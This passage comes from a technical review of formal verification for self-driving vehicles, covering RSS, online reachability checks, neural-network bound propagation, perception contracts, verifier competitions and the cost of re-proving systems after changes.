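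To handle changing conditions, they propose dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, such as "flat, dry road" or "hill with possible ice", each with its own braking limits and proved distance. The car switches between them as it drives, and can switch early, for example before a bridge on a near-freezing night. This keeps the proofs simple, but the car must now recognise which small domain it is in, which it can do only with some probability. If it mistakes black ice for a wet road, it keeps the wet-road distance and the proof does not apply.

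Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They accept that the guarantee fails if the lead car brakes harder than assumed, but argue that every driver has to make some assumption. A car that made none about B would have to treat each car ahead as stationary, which would increase the gap in the first example from 40 metres to 65. They want regulators to choose the values, with different ones for wet roads, ice and snow.

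IEEE 2846, an industry standard from 2022, sets out which assumptions about other road users a safety model has to consider in common scenarios, such as how hard the vehicle ahead may brake, but it does not fix the values. A manufacturer that assumes braking of up to 6 m/s² may follow at 32 metres, while one that assumes 8 m/s² must keep 40 metres, and both can cite a valid proof. Hasuo sees such standards mainly as a way to settle who is liable, because if everyone's duties are explicit, a collision means that somebody has failed in theirs. This is useful to courts and insurers, but it does not protect passengers from a collision that another road user causes.

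*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) classifies the behaviours that a driving system should demonstrate. It treats RSS distances as only one possible source of thresholds for safety metrics, and it treats the safety case as a separate task.

### Computing where everyone else could be

In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff have the car verify each planned path shortly before driving it. They argue that no two traffic situations are the same and that, even after grouping similar ones, engineers would have too many to verify in advance. The same problem limits RSS.

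The check uses each road user's reachable set, which contains every position and speed that the road user could have at a given time. For a car that is free to brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the possible positions span 5 metres of lane after one second and 20 metres after two. The software may make the set larger than necessary to simplify the calculation. This leaves the automated vehicle fewer permitted manoeuvres, but it cannot cause the check to miss a possible collision.

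Assuming that other traffic obeys the law shrinks the set of positions it could reach. Suppose a car wants to cross a junction, and another car is approaching on the main road, 50 metres away, travelling at 10 m/s and able to accelerate at 3 m/s². The other car could arrive in 3.3 seconds if it accelerated all the way, but it needs at least 3.8 seconds if it keeps to a speed limit of 50 km/h. A crossing that takes 3.5 seconds therefore passes the check only if the software assumes lawful driving.

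*Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes how to make this reduction more precise. Its method checks the rules over another car's whole movement, whereas the simple method computes everything the car could physically reach and then deletes the unlawful parts. The simple method keeps positions that are lawful in themselves but that the car could reach only by breaking a rule on the way. Excluding them gives a smaller set that still contains all lawful behaviour, which leaves more room for the automated car's own plans.

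Each cycle then goes as follows:

1. The sensors report the positions and speeds of other road users, with an error margin.
2. The software computes their reachable sets for the next few seconds.
3. The ordinary planner proposes a path, and the software adds a fallback manoeuvre to the end of its first part, such as braking to a stop in the lane.
4. The software checks that the car would not touch any reachable set at any time during that first part or the fallback.
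5. If the check succeeds, the car drives the first part and stores the fallback. If it fails, the planner can try another path. If no path passes in time, the car carries out the fallback from the previous cycle.

The loop invariant is "the car has a verified fallback". It is true at the start if the car is parked somewhere safe, and step 5 preserves it. Engineers need to prove this only once, because the proof does not depend on the shape of the road or the number of vehicles. The planner can be any program, since a bad proposal fails the check.

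The choice of fallback affects how the car drives. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, point out that a gentle stop takes longer, so the software has to predict further ahead, where the reachable sets are larger and more paths fail the safety check. From 50 km/h, a car needs about 3.5 seconds to stop at 4 m/s² and 7 seconds at 2 m/s². They chose 4 m/s² as a compromise. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example in a fast lane, and this is a problem for fallback design in general.

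### Road tests, computing time and language models

*Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) allows typically 10 to 100 milliseconds for the set calculation, which has to finish before the next control decision. A car at 20 m/s covers 0.2 to 2 metres in that time. If the calculation is late, the software can treat the path as rejected and use the stored fallback, so slow computing interrupts the car's progress without making it unsafe.

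Researchers have met this deadline on real vehicles. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) reports test drives of the method at Carnegie Mellon University, and the 2019 paper on pedestrians cites lane changes with a Cadillac SRX. These drives were far too short to show how often the method's assumptions hold in traffic.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, extended the method to arbitrary urban traffic. Their guarantee, which they call "legal safety", is that the automated car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. They tested it in critical situations recorded in city traffic. One test used a planner that was unaware of other road users. Such a planner would eventually cause a collision on its own,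 but the car executed only safe paths because the check rejected the others.

According to a press release from the Technical University of Munich (2020), the safety layer did not make the car drive worse in simulation, and it brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies. The test with the blind planner is good evidence that the layer does not depend on the planner. It is weaker evidence that the method could drastically reduce accidents, as the paper concludes, because a few recorded situations cannot show how often road users break the law or sensors miss them.

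Because the check accepts proposals from any source, researchers now use it to supervise AI models that nobody could verify directly. *SanDRA* (2025) has a large language model suggest driving actions, such as following the car ahead, and uses reachable sets to check whether the car can carry them out safely. It uses other vehicles' most likely paths to rule out manoeuvres that would break traffic rules, and their full reachable sets to rule out collisions. A wrong guess about another driver's intentions can therefore lead the car to break a rule, such as keeping the required distance, but does not affect the collision check.

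*MakSafe* (2026) also checks safety rules before the car acts, but it checks them separately on each branch of a tree of predicted futures. Engineers can then see which action leads to which violation. The results cover only the futures in the tree, so they depend on how well the forecast represents what other drivers might do.

### Situations that need no new proof, and situations the check misses

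Online verification usually needs no new proof when the traffic scenario changes, because it runs the same calculation on new inputs, such as a junction with five arms, a lorry parked across half the lane or twice as many cyclists as usual. RSS would need a new rule for any of these that its existing rules do not cover. This is the main advantage of online verification, and it matters most for a service expanding to new cities.

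One advantage of RSS is that a court or regulator can check its distance formula with a pocket calculator, which is hardly possible with thousands of computed sets. The two methods also work well together. *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, by Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, lists work that combines RSS with predictions of where traffic could go.

Neither method guarantees anything once another road user does something that its assumptions exclude. In the junction example, a driver who ignores the speed limit can reach the crossing after 3.3 seconds, when the automated car still needs 0.2 seconds to clear it. Human drivers often break the law, as they did at the school bus in Austin. The software could drop the speed limit from its assumptions for a driver who is already speeding, but not for one who is about to start.

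Dropping all the legal assumptions would make the car useless. An oncoming car on an ordinary two-lane road can cross the centre line in about a second. If the software had to allow for that, every oncoming vehicle's reachable set would cover the automated car's lane, and the check would reject every path past it. Engineers have to decide, outside the proof, which offences are frequent enough to allow for.

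The software computes no reachable set for an object that perception misses, so it treats the space around that object as free. Road users hidden from view are easier to handle, because the software knows which areas its sensors cannot see. It can assume, as Orzechowski and colleagues do, that someone may emerge from those areas, and slow the vehicle.

The software can also apply the wrong model to a road user that is on its list. If it takes an electric scooter for a pedestrian who moves at up to 5 km/h, it expects the rider to cover less than 3 metres in two seconds, but a rider at 20 km/h covers 11 metres. The same kind of error occurs when an ambulance lawfully drives through a red light and the software's version of traffic law has no exemption for it. The ambulance's computed reachable set then ends at the stop line, even though the ambulance is already in the junction.

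## Cameras and neural networks: the part without a complete specification

The proofs in the last three sections start from a list of road users and their positions. Neural networks usually produce this list. A neural network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a training program adjusts to fit examples. Proving such a network correct is hard partly because of its size, but mostly because nobody can write down what "correct" means.

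### Why "detect every pedestrian" cannot be a formula

A small colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 brightness values. To turn "detect every pedestrian" into a specification, an engineer would need a formula over those values that is true exactly when the image shows a pedestrian. The formula would have to be true for a person in a wheelchair and a child half hidden by a van, and false for a poster of a runner. Anyone who could write that formula could use it as the detector instead of a neural network.

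Developers use labelled data in place of a complete specification. People mark the pedestrians in a large set of images, and the network learns to reproduce the marks. The labels define correct behaviour only for those images, whereas a complete specification has to cover every image the camera could take.

Engineers can avoid the problem by writing the requirement for the whole car. "Keep a safe distance from every object" refers to positions rather than pixels, and a simulator stores the position of each object. *Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, 2021) describes tests of this kind with a pedestrian who hesitates while crossing. More than 1,000 simulated runs produced several dozen safety violations. When the researchers repeated selected cases on a test track with a real car and a dummy, they observed several unsafe runs and one collision.

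A proof needs more than such tests because it must connect the car's requirement to the network. Researchers have made this connection by calculating limits on the network's output, or by assuming a limit on its error and proving the rest of the car safe.

### Bound propagation

A network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. The most common kind, ReLU, outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A test sends one image through the layers, while bound propagation sends a whole set through at once and computes limits on the network's output that hold for every image in the set.

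Take a tiny network whose only input s lies between 0 and 1. It has two neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(0, s)  h₂ = max(0, s − 0.5)  y = h₁ − 2h₂

Tests at s = 0 and s = 1 both give y = 0, but halfway between them y is 0.5.

The simplest calculation finds a range for each neuron separately. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between −1 and 1. These limits are correct but too wide, because they combine the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, which never occur together.

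A better calculation encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, so that the bounds still depend on s. The first neuron is simply s. The second lies between 0 and s/2, so y lies between 0 and s, and therefore between 0 and 1. Splitting the input range at 0.5 tightens these limits. In the lower half, h₂ is zero and y = s, and in the upper half, y = 1 − s. The limits are then 0 and 0.5, which is the true range.

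If the specification required y to stay below 0.6, only the last of the three calculations would prove that it does, even though all three are for the same network. The calculated limits can be wider than the true range of y but never narrower, so a failed proof can mean either that the network is unsafe or that the limits are too loose.

The engineers also have to choose the set of images. Most verification work uses the set of images made by changing each pixel of one image by at most a small amount. This simplifies the mathematics, but a set large enough to include a night-time version of a daytime image would also contain countless images that no camera could produce.

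### Four steering networks and a dial for fog

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, chose a set that follows the weather more closely. They used two roads in the CARLA driving simulator, a highway and an urban arterial. For each road, they trained one network on clear images and another on a mix of clear, fog, night and low-sun images. Each network turned a camera image directly into a steering angle, while a separate program held the car at 20 mph. The networks had 5,152 to 101,888 ReLU neurons.

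The researchers rendered each point on the road twice from the same camera position, once in clear conditions and once in, say, fog. They then blended the two images:

image(s) = clear + s × (fog − clear), with s between 0 and 1

The number s sets the strength of the fog, from 0 (clear) to 1 (full strength). At each position, the verifier handles one unknown number, s, instead of thousands of pixels. The researchers divided the range of s into 16 pieces and calculated limits for each piece with CROWN, an algorithm that uses straight lines as in the example above.

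They had first tried a physical formula for fog. It produced images similar to the simulator's foggy images, but the network reacted to them far more strongly. They left out rain because the simulator draws it partly at random, and blending two images cannot reproduce that randomness.

The safety limit came from the width of the lane. The car had 0.67 metres to spare on each side. A steering error δ (in radians) that lasts for T seconds moves a car with speed v and wheelbase L sideways by about

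v²T²δ/(2L)

Steering error here is the difference between a network's steering on the disturbed image and its steering on the clear one. With T set to 1.85 seconds, an error of about 0.84 degrees uses up the spare room. The researchers fitted T to the highway drives and kept the same value for the arterial road. They certified a network for a condition if its error, averaged over the lap, stayed within this limit at every strength of the disturbance.

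They also drove three laps in each case:

| Road and training images | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Stayed in lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway, mixed | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified |
| Arterial, clear only | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
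| Arterial, mixed | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, certified |

The calculation and the drives agree in 10 of the 12 cases. In the other two, the mixed-trained network drove the arterial road cleanly in fog and at night but could not be certified. No single strength of fog or darkness pushed its average error over the limit, but the calculation also covers strengths that change from one position to the next. The worst combinations raised the average error to 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. The network does make these errors on those images, so they are not the result of loose bounds in the calculation. Varying the strength is a reasonable test because real fog is patchy, even if the worst arrangement of patches is very unlikely.

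On the arterial road, the network trained on clear images had its worst errors at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun. They reached 1.01 times the limit at a fog strength of 0.41 and 1.87 times the limit at a low-sun strength of 0.60. At full strength, its average error was 0.69 of the limit in fog and 0.37 in low sun, so it would have passed in both conditions if the error had been calculated only at full strength.

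These figures do not explain why the car left its lane in fog and in low sun, although Ghalan and colleagues use them to do so. The car drove in both conditions at full strength, where the calculated error was within the limit. Nobody drove it at the intermediate strengths, so the predictions of failure there remain untested.

Averaging over the lap is a more likely cause. On the arterial road, the average covers 133 positions about 14 metres apart. An error of ten times the limit at two neighbouring positions would take the car out of its lane but add only 0.15 of the limit to the average. The researchers tried using the single worst position instead, but that rejected networks that drove well. Their certificate is useful evidence about steady drift but does not prove that the car stays in its lane. In the certified low-sun case on the arterial road, the car drifted 0.67 metres, using all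 the room it had.

The paper also stresses that trying ten strengths at each of the 133 positions would take 10¹³³ combinations, which is too many to drive. But each position contributes to the average separately, so a tester could find the worst combination by running the network on 1,330 images. Bound propagation has the advantage of also covering the strengths between those ten, and it took only a few minutes per case.

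### Why the highway result did not carry over

The same method, with the same safety limit, certified the mixed-trained network in all three conditions on the highway but only in low sun on the arterial road. Ghalan and colleagues looked for a cause in the networks but found none. Smaller networks had wider limits in fog, and using the highway's image resolution did not help. They trained 16 more networks for the arterial road and drove 83 laps under a stricter pass mark, and none of the 16 passed.

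They attributed the difference to the road itself. The arterial road has longer straights but much tighter bends, with a minimum radius of 22 to 27 metres compared with 45 to 63 on the highway. A certificate from one road is therefore poor evidence about another, even at the same speed and in the same weather.

Moving from simulation to a real road would be harder still, because the method needs a clear and a foggy image from exactly the same position, and a real drive cannot provide both. A 41% blend of the two images may also look different from thin fog, because fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The networks controlled only steering, at a constant speed, so the study did not address braking for a pedestrian.

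### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois takes a different approach, which does not require looking inside the network. A perception contract states how far perception may be from the truth, and the researchers prove that the controller is safe within that margin. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a function M that gives, for each true state x of the vehicle, a set M(x) of permitted estimates. It has to meet two conditions:

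1. Conformance: in every state and environment that the contract covers, perception's estimate lies in M(x).
2. Correctness: the vehicle meets its requirement whichever estimates from M(x) the controller receives.

In the braking example, a car at 20 m/s could accelerate only if the gap was at least 36 metres. Suppose a contract limits perception's overestimate of the gap to two metres. The controller can then require a measured gap of at least 38 metres, and the old proof still holds. When perception is accurate, the car keeps a slightly longer distance than necessary.

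The margin can vary with the state. For example, a car in the middle of its lane can tolerate a larger position error than a car near the edge. This makes a contract more useful than the network's overall accuracy figure, which counts harmless and dangerous errors alike.

Engineers can prove correctness with the methods from earlier sections, but they usually have to estimate conformance from samples. If a share p̂ of n samples meets the contract, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share p satisfies

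p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

For 95% confidence that the true share is at most one percentage point below the measured one, n must be about 15,000 samples. The samples must also come from the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. Even 99% conformance is low for a camera that supplies ten images a second, because on average one estimate every ten seconds would fall outside the contract. The guarantee for the whole vehicle therefore combines a theorem about the controller with a statistical estimate of how often perception meets its contract.

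### From lane keeping to landing

The group first applied the idea to lane keeping. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) studied a simulated Polaris GEM e2, a small electric vehicle that found its lane with a network called LaneNet. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026), the researchers built the contract from data and verified its correctness by program analysis. They could then prove that the car would stay in its lane if LaneNet's estimates conformed to the contract.

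Li and colleagues extended the method to an aircraft that uses a camera to land, starting 2,300 metres from the touchdown area. Their algorithm begins with a wide range of lighting conditions. If the resulting contract is too loose to prove a safe landing, the algorithm narrows the range until the proof succeeds or it finds conditions in which the landing fails. The algorithm identified a low sun as a possible cause of failure. Its output is in effect part of an operational design domain, calculated from the safety requirement rather than chosen by the manufacturer.

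Some of this work has been tested on real aircraft. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, landed a quadcopter safely using a controller with a learned contract, while a controller without one failed. Quanta Magazine reported in January 2024 that the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the guarantees for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and that Boeing planned to try them on an experimental aeroplane that year.

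A contract is hard to use on the road because it starts from the car's true state, which the car does not know. Miao and colleagues therefore reverse it. Their software works out which true states could have produced a given estimate, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. They tested this in CARLA on adaptive cruise control with lane keeping, in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but 45 were unsafe with real perception networks, all of them in rain and fog. The correction made 33 of these safe and lengthened journeys by only 2.8% on average.

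The other 12 failed because perception did not conform to the contract. The researchers had learned the contract from about 5,000 samples, and in tests it contained the true state only 91.2% of the time. Their theorem guarantees safety in every scenario if perception conforms to the contract, which was the one condition nobody had proved.

### The size of network that verifiers can handle

Perception contracts became popular partly because direct verification did not work for large networks. Fremont and colleagues wrote in 2021 that existing methods did not scale to complex learned perception, and in 2023 Li and colleagues considered their landing system well beyond what verifiers could handle.

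Verifiers have improved since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The largest network, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for this network. Each property stated that the network would still recognise a particular photograph after small changes to some or all of its 150,528 pixel values, with as few as one value changed.

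Verification can fail because a network violates the property being checked, not only because the network is large. Three networks for recognising traffic signs have fewer than two million parameters each, but no tool proved any of their 45 properties. The winning tool found counterexamples to 36 of them, so no verifier could have proved those.

The tools did better on a cut-down version of the object detector YOLO that takes 52-by-52-pixel images. The winning tool proved 66 of 72 properties, each of which required the network to keep detecting an object when the image changed slightly. Such a proof does not cover objects that the network misses in the original image.

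Another set of properties comes closer to a specification of perception. One network generates a camera image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and another estimates the distance from the image, so the verifier can compare the estimate with the chosen distance. The best tools proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. But these results cover only images the first network can generate, so someone still has to show that those images represent what a real camera sees.

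Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One such network in the competition, which sorts tiny photographs into ten categories, got 57% of them right. The verifier could prove for only 35% of the photographs that the answer would stay right if every pixel changed by up to 3% of the brightness range.

The verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues list eight tools that gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample in the main part of the competition. The winner had one such result, and the runner-up, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, had none. The competition does not yet require proofs that a separate program can check, in the way that KeYmaera X's core checks proofs, but the organisers name this as a long-term goal.

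Developers rarely publish the size of the networks in their cars. Guan and colleagues describe a shift from networks that only steer to unified planners and models that combine vision, language and action. Models that process both images and language commonly have billions of parameters, at least ten times as many as VGG-16. Most of these models are based on the transformer. The competition's transformer networks had only two or three layers, and the winner proved 123 of their 200 properties. A driving network must also process a continuous stream of images from several cameras, whereas the VGG-16 proofs each cover one photograph.

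## What must be proved again when the scenario changes

Driving systems keep changing after their developers have proved something about them. A service expands to a new city, winter comes, or a new software release replaces the old one, as happened at Waymo after 77 days. Whether a proof survives depends on which part of its model the change affects:

| Change | Effect on the proof | What engineers have to do |
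|---|---|---|
| A value changes, and the controller uses the new value | The theorem already covers the new value | Update the number |
| A value changes, and the controller keeps the old one | The theorem stays true but no longer applies to the car | Notice the change, which the proof does not help them do |
| The equations of motion, the road users or the sensors change | The old proof concerns a different system | Find a new invariant and prove the new model |
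| The code or the proof tool changes | The theorem about the design stands, but the software may no longer match it, or the proof may no longer run | Check the code again or repair the proof |

### New values in an old proof

The braking proof uses symbols for its quantities, so a manufacturer that fits weaker brakes only has to put a new number into the test for accelerating.

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) likewise uses symbols for limits such as the braking rate, to cover a whole family of wheeled robots. It suggests that engineers insert either the lowest braking rate in the robot's specification or the rate available on the current terrain. The limits can also come from statistics, such as the range of most obstacle speeds, but then the guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

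Putting numbers into a proved formula can introduce errors, because the proof does not cover that step. The paper's table of minimum distances from moving obstacles repeats the distances for stationary ones. One row describes a robot moving at 1 m/s that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and decides every 0.05 seconds, with an obstacle that may approach at 1 m/s. The table gives 0.61 metres, but the proved formula gives 1.70 metres. A robot that used the table's figure could hit the obstacle, even though the theorem is correct.

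### The same car on a wet road

In the braking example, a car at 20 m/s could accelerate at 2 m/s² for one cycle of 0.1 seconds if the gap was at least 36 metres. That figure assumed braking at 6 m/s². If rain reduces the available braking to 3 m/s², the same formula gives

2.01 + 20.2²/(2 × 3) ≈ 70 metres

A controller that knows about the rain keeps 70 metres, and the theorem applies as before. A controller that doesn't know lets the car accelerate at 36 metres. One cycle later the car is 34 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20.2 m/s. It brakes as hard as the road allows and reaches the obstacle at

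√(20.2² − 2 × 3 × 34) ≈ 14 m/s

or about 51 km/h. The theorem for 6 m/s² is still true but does not cover this car.

The controller also has to detect the rain and widen the gap before the car enters the wet stretch, as Koopman and colleagues proposed for icy bridges. With braking of 3 m/s² and a gap of 36 metres, the car can stop in time only from 14.7 m/s or less. At 20 m/s, the invariant for the new braking rate requires a gap of 66.7 metres, so it is already false if the controller switches to that rate only as the car enters. The proof covers every braking rate, but it assumes that the rate stays the same for the whole drive.

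One of the ground-robot models covers grip that varies along the way. In every cycle, the surroundings determine a factor between a known minimum and 1, which multiplies the robot's chosen acceleration or braking. The worst case is accelerating on a good surface and then having to brake on a slippery one. With a minimum factor of 0.5, the proved gap for the example car is again 70 metres.

The car no longer has to detect rain, but it must now keep 70 metres on dry roads too, because the next stretch could be wet. The minimum factor is also an assumption, and ice that leaves a third of the normal grip would violate it without warning, just as rain violated the original one.

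### Moving obstacles, bends and sensor errors

Other changes alter the model's structure, and no choice of numbers can make the old theorem cover them. The ground-robot paper contains 15 theorems, 11 about safety and four about progress, each proved in KeYmaera.

The first model has a robot that drives in arcs among stationary obstacles. Its condition for accelerating and its invariant, that the gap exceeds v²/(2b), are algebraically the same as in the braking example, but it needed its own proof because a robot driving in an arc follows different equations of motion. Their exact solution contains sines and cosines, and the prover's algorithms cannot decide arithmetic that includes them. The researchers instead proved that the robot stays inside a square around its previous position, which extends no further in each direction than the distance the robot has driven.

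In the next model the obstacles move, and the old invariant fails. Suppose a car at 20 m/s is 34 metres from a cyclist who is riding towards it at 5 m/s. The gap is larger than the braking distance of 33.3 metres, so the old invariant is true. But the car takes 3.3 seconds to stop, and in that time the cyclist covers 16.7 metres. The invariant needs another term for the obstacle's top speed V:

if the robot is moving, then gap > v²/(2b) + Vv/b

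The requirement had to change as well. No controller can stop a cyclist from riding into a stationary car, so the researchers proved only that the robot never touches an obstacle while the robot is moving. They call this passive safety. A robot could satisfy it by stopping in front of a cyclist who has no room left to brake. A further model therefore requires the robot to leave obstacles enough room to stop, and its proof has to show that the obstacle has at least one way to stop in that room.

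The last column of this table applies the proved conditions to the car in the braking example. Obstacles may move at up to 5 m/s from the second row on, and each later row makes one change to the second row's model.

| Model | What the gap has to cover | Gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacles | One control cycle and the braking distance | 36 m |
| Moving obstacles | Also the distance an obstacle covers before the car stops | 53 m |
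| Room for obstacles to stop, if they react within 1 second and brake at 3 m/s² | Also the obstacle's own stopping distance | 63 m |
| Position known to within 1 metre | Also the position error | 54 m |
| Speed known to within 0.5 m/s | The same distances at the highest speed the car might have | 56 m |
| Brakes that may deliver only half their force | The same distances with half the braking | 104 m |

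Mitsch and colleagues also made the robot less cautious by letting it choose any acceleration between full braking and full acceleration, the only two options in the early models. They could not just insert the chosen value into the old formula. If the robot brakes to a standstill before the end of a cycle, the formula gives it a negative speed for the remaining time, as if it were reversing, and the resulting distance is too short. The new condition needs a separate case for when the robot stops mid-cycle.

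Another model uses the distance between an obstacle and the robot's actual arc. A robot moving at 4 m/s around a circle with a circumference of 2 metres drives 4 metres in a second but is never more than 0.64 metres from where it started. The older condition would have required room for all 4 metres.

Some changes affected the structure of the proof more than the formula. Letting obstacles turn at any moment, and not only when the robot makes a decision, required a second loop inside the first, with its own invariant. Giving each obstacle its own speed limit required an extended version of the logic that can express statements about all obstacles at once. A robot with a limited field of view is responsible only for obstacles it can see, and it must be able to stop before it leaves the area it could see when it chose its path.

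The four progress theorems concern reaching a waypoint and crossing an intersection, each with and without a deadline. Proving them requires measuring how much of the journey is left and showing that this amount can shrink. For the intersection, the researchers assumed that the obstacle never drops below a minimum speed. If a lorry breaks down in the intersection, that assumption is false and the theorems no longer guarantee that the robot can get across.

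### How much work the new proofs took

Mitsch and colleagues report that KeYmaera carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically. The researchers supplied the invariants by hand, and most of the other manual steps were simple arithmetic simplifications. The figure measures steps rather than hours, and an invariant that takes a week to find may enter the proof in a single step, so a manufacturer cannot work out from it how many people it would need.

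Two other papers also describe the burden. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer, in *Refactoring, Refinement, and Reasoning*, write that every change to a model requires verifying it again. They cite earlier work on robots and traffic in which researchers proved all the properties again after adding a feature such as sensor error. Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, still describe repeated full checks as a burden of developing a system in small steps. Both papers propose refinement as a way to avoid the repetition. Neither gives working times for the repeated proofs, so the claim that they are a heavy burden is plausible but unmeasured.

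Part of the work is rerunning old proofs on the new model. In *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch, Passmore and Platzer (2014) recommend saving the strategy behind each arithmetic proof, because replaying it shows whether the proof still applies after a change.

KeYmaera X records the steps of a proof as a script, as Mitsch (2021) describes in *Implicit and Explicit Proof Management in KeYmaera X*. Users can divide a proof into lemmas and reuse those that a change does not affect. They can also state a lemma with a placeholder and fill it in later, so that the placeholder stands for a whole requirement just as a symbol stands for a number. But a recorded step can refer to an exact formula, so an edit may stop the script even though the theorem is still true. A new release of the prover can also stop the script, as Ishii found when re-proving the robot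 model for Autoware.

A proof script that still runs after an edit may prove less than it did before. Prebet and Platzer give the example of an engineer who adds a variable that nothing else in the program uses. The new code checks that the variable is 0 and then sets it to 1. Inside the control loop, the check fails in the second cycle, and the logic discards the run. A safety proof of the edited model could still succeed, but it would cover only the first cycle of the drive. Engineers therefore need to check after each edit that the model can still do everything the car can do.

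### Re-checking a planner during development

A team from Bosch, Volkswagen's software company Cariad and the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler took a more automatic approach. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, König, Heinzemann and colleagues checked successive versions of the behavioural planner in a motorway driving system while other developers were still writing it. Their software translates the planner's C++ code into a mathematical model and combines it with a model of the traffic. A program called a model checker then searches all possible behaviours of the combined model for a collision that is at least partly the automated car's fault.

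The traffic model is a straight road with three lanes. Once a second, each of the other cars may change its acceleration to any value between −8 and 6 m/s², start a lane change or abandon one. The model excludes a manoeuvre only if the automated car could not avoid a crash by staying in its lane and immediately braking at up to 8 m/s². The team checked the part of the planner that decides when to move to a faster lane. That part has more than 1,000 lines of code.

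The model checker found two serious errors. In one, the planner tracked only the nearest car ahead. When that car sped up and began to leave the lane, the planner accelerated too, although a car further ahead was braking hard. In the other, the planner checked only the adjacent lane, so the automated car moved into the middle lane just as another car entered it from the far side. König and colleagues confirmed both errors by replaying them in a simulator with the full driving software.

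The second error also shows why a proof for one road may not apply to a wider one. On a carriageway with two lanes, no car can merge from two lanes away, so a planner that checks only the adjacent lane may be correct. If the motorway gained a third lane, a proof for two lanes would still be valid, but it would not cover the wider road.

The team considered about two minutes acceptable for a check on each proposed code change, about four hours for a nightly check, and five days or more before a release. It used two kinds of search. A bounded search examines only a limited number of steps, so it can find errors but never prove that there are none. An unbounded search can do both. Many of the averages below are the team's estimates:

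| Other cars | Bounded search | Unbounded search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute or less (over 50 runs) | 30 seconds (6 runs) |
| 2 | 1 minute or less (over 30 runs) | 1 to 7 hours (over 50 runs) |
| 3 | 2 minutes or less (about 10 runs) | 16.6 hours (2 runs) |
| 4 | 2 minutes or less (about 10 runs) | 5.7 days (1 run) |
| 5 | 5 minutes or less (about 10 runs) | none reported |
| 10 | 19.6 minutes (2 runs) | none reported |

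Bounded checks with up to four other cars are therefore fast enough to run on every code change. This is the best evidence that a company can re-check real planning code as fast as its developers change it. But the figures are times for finding an error, since the planner still contained errors and the team expected every timed run to end with one. The team proved only a simplified version of the planner, about 100 lines long, free of such collisions, after fixing both errors in it.

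The averages also leave out runs that the team had to stop. With three or four other cars, unbounded searches often ran for days or weeks without finishing, especially with early versions of the traffic model. A small change to the code could double or triple the running time, and nobody could predict whether a search would take a minute or two weeks. The model checker also tended to return the same error until somebody fixed it. To find the second error in the same version of the planner, the team had to prevent the automated car from changing lanes in one of the searches.

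People have to maintain the connection between the planner and the traffic model. Developers mark variables in the C++ code with comments that link them to quantities in the model, such as the car's own speed. Developers without experience of model checking could update these comments for everyday changes, but an expert handled the more complex ones. König and colleagues call the extra effort tolerable but did not measure it. They expect the effort to be fairly high when the planner needs information that the traffic model does not contain. A motorway with bends or slip roads would also require an extended model, much as the Urban Challenge controllers had to be recomputed for each new map.

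### What proof maintenance cost for an operating-system kernel

The best-documented case of long-term proof maintenance comes from operating systems rather than driving. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use the memory and the processor. Its developers proved that the C code does what its specification requires and have kept the proof current as the code has changed.

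Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, reports that the original proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for every line of verified code. Design, documentation, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years, including research and tool development that a second project would not have to repeat.

That was the cost of the first proof. In *Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification*, Klein and Kolanski (2021) describe change as inevitable and list the work of changing proofs as a cost on top of changing the software. The kernel's developers recorded this cost for several early changes:

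- They designed and built a new system call that combined existing ones in a day, and updated the proof in less than a week.
- They added interrupts and a new way of managing memory in several person-months. The proof took another 1.5 to 2 person-years, about a third of the time they had already spent on verification.
- They introduced a permission that programs can use only once. It affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to prove, or 17% of the original proof effort, because it broke properties on which proofs throughout the kernel relied.

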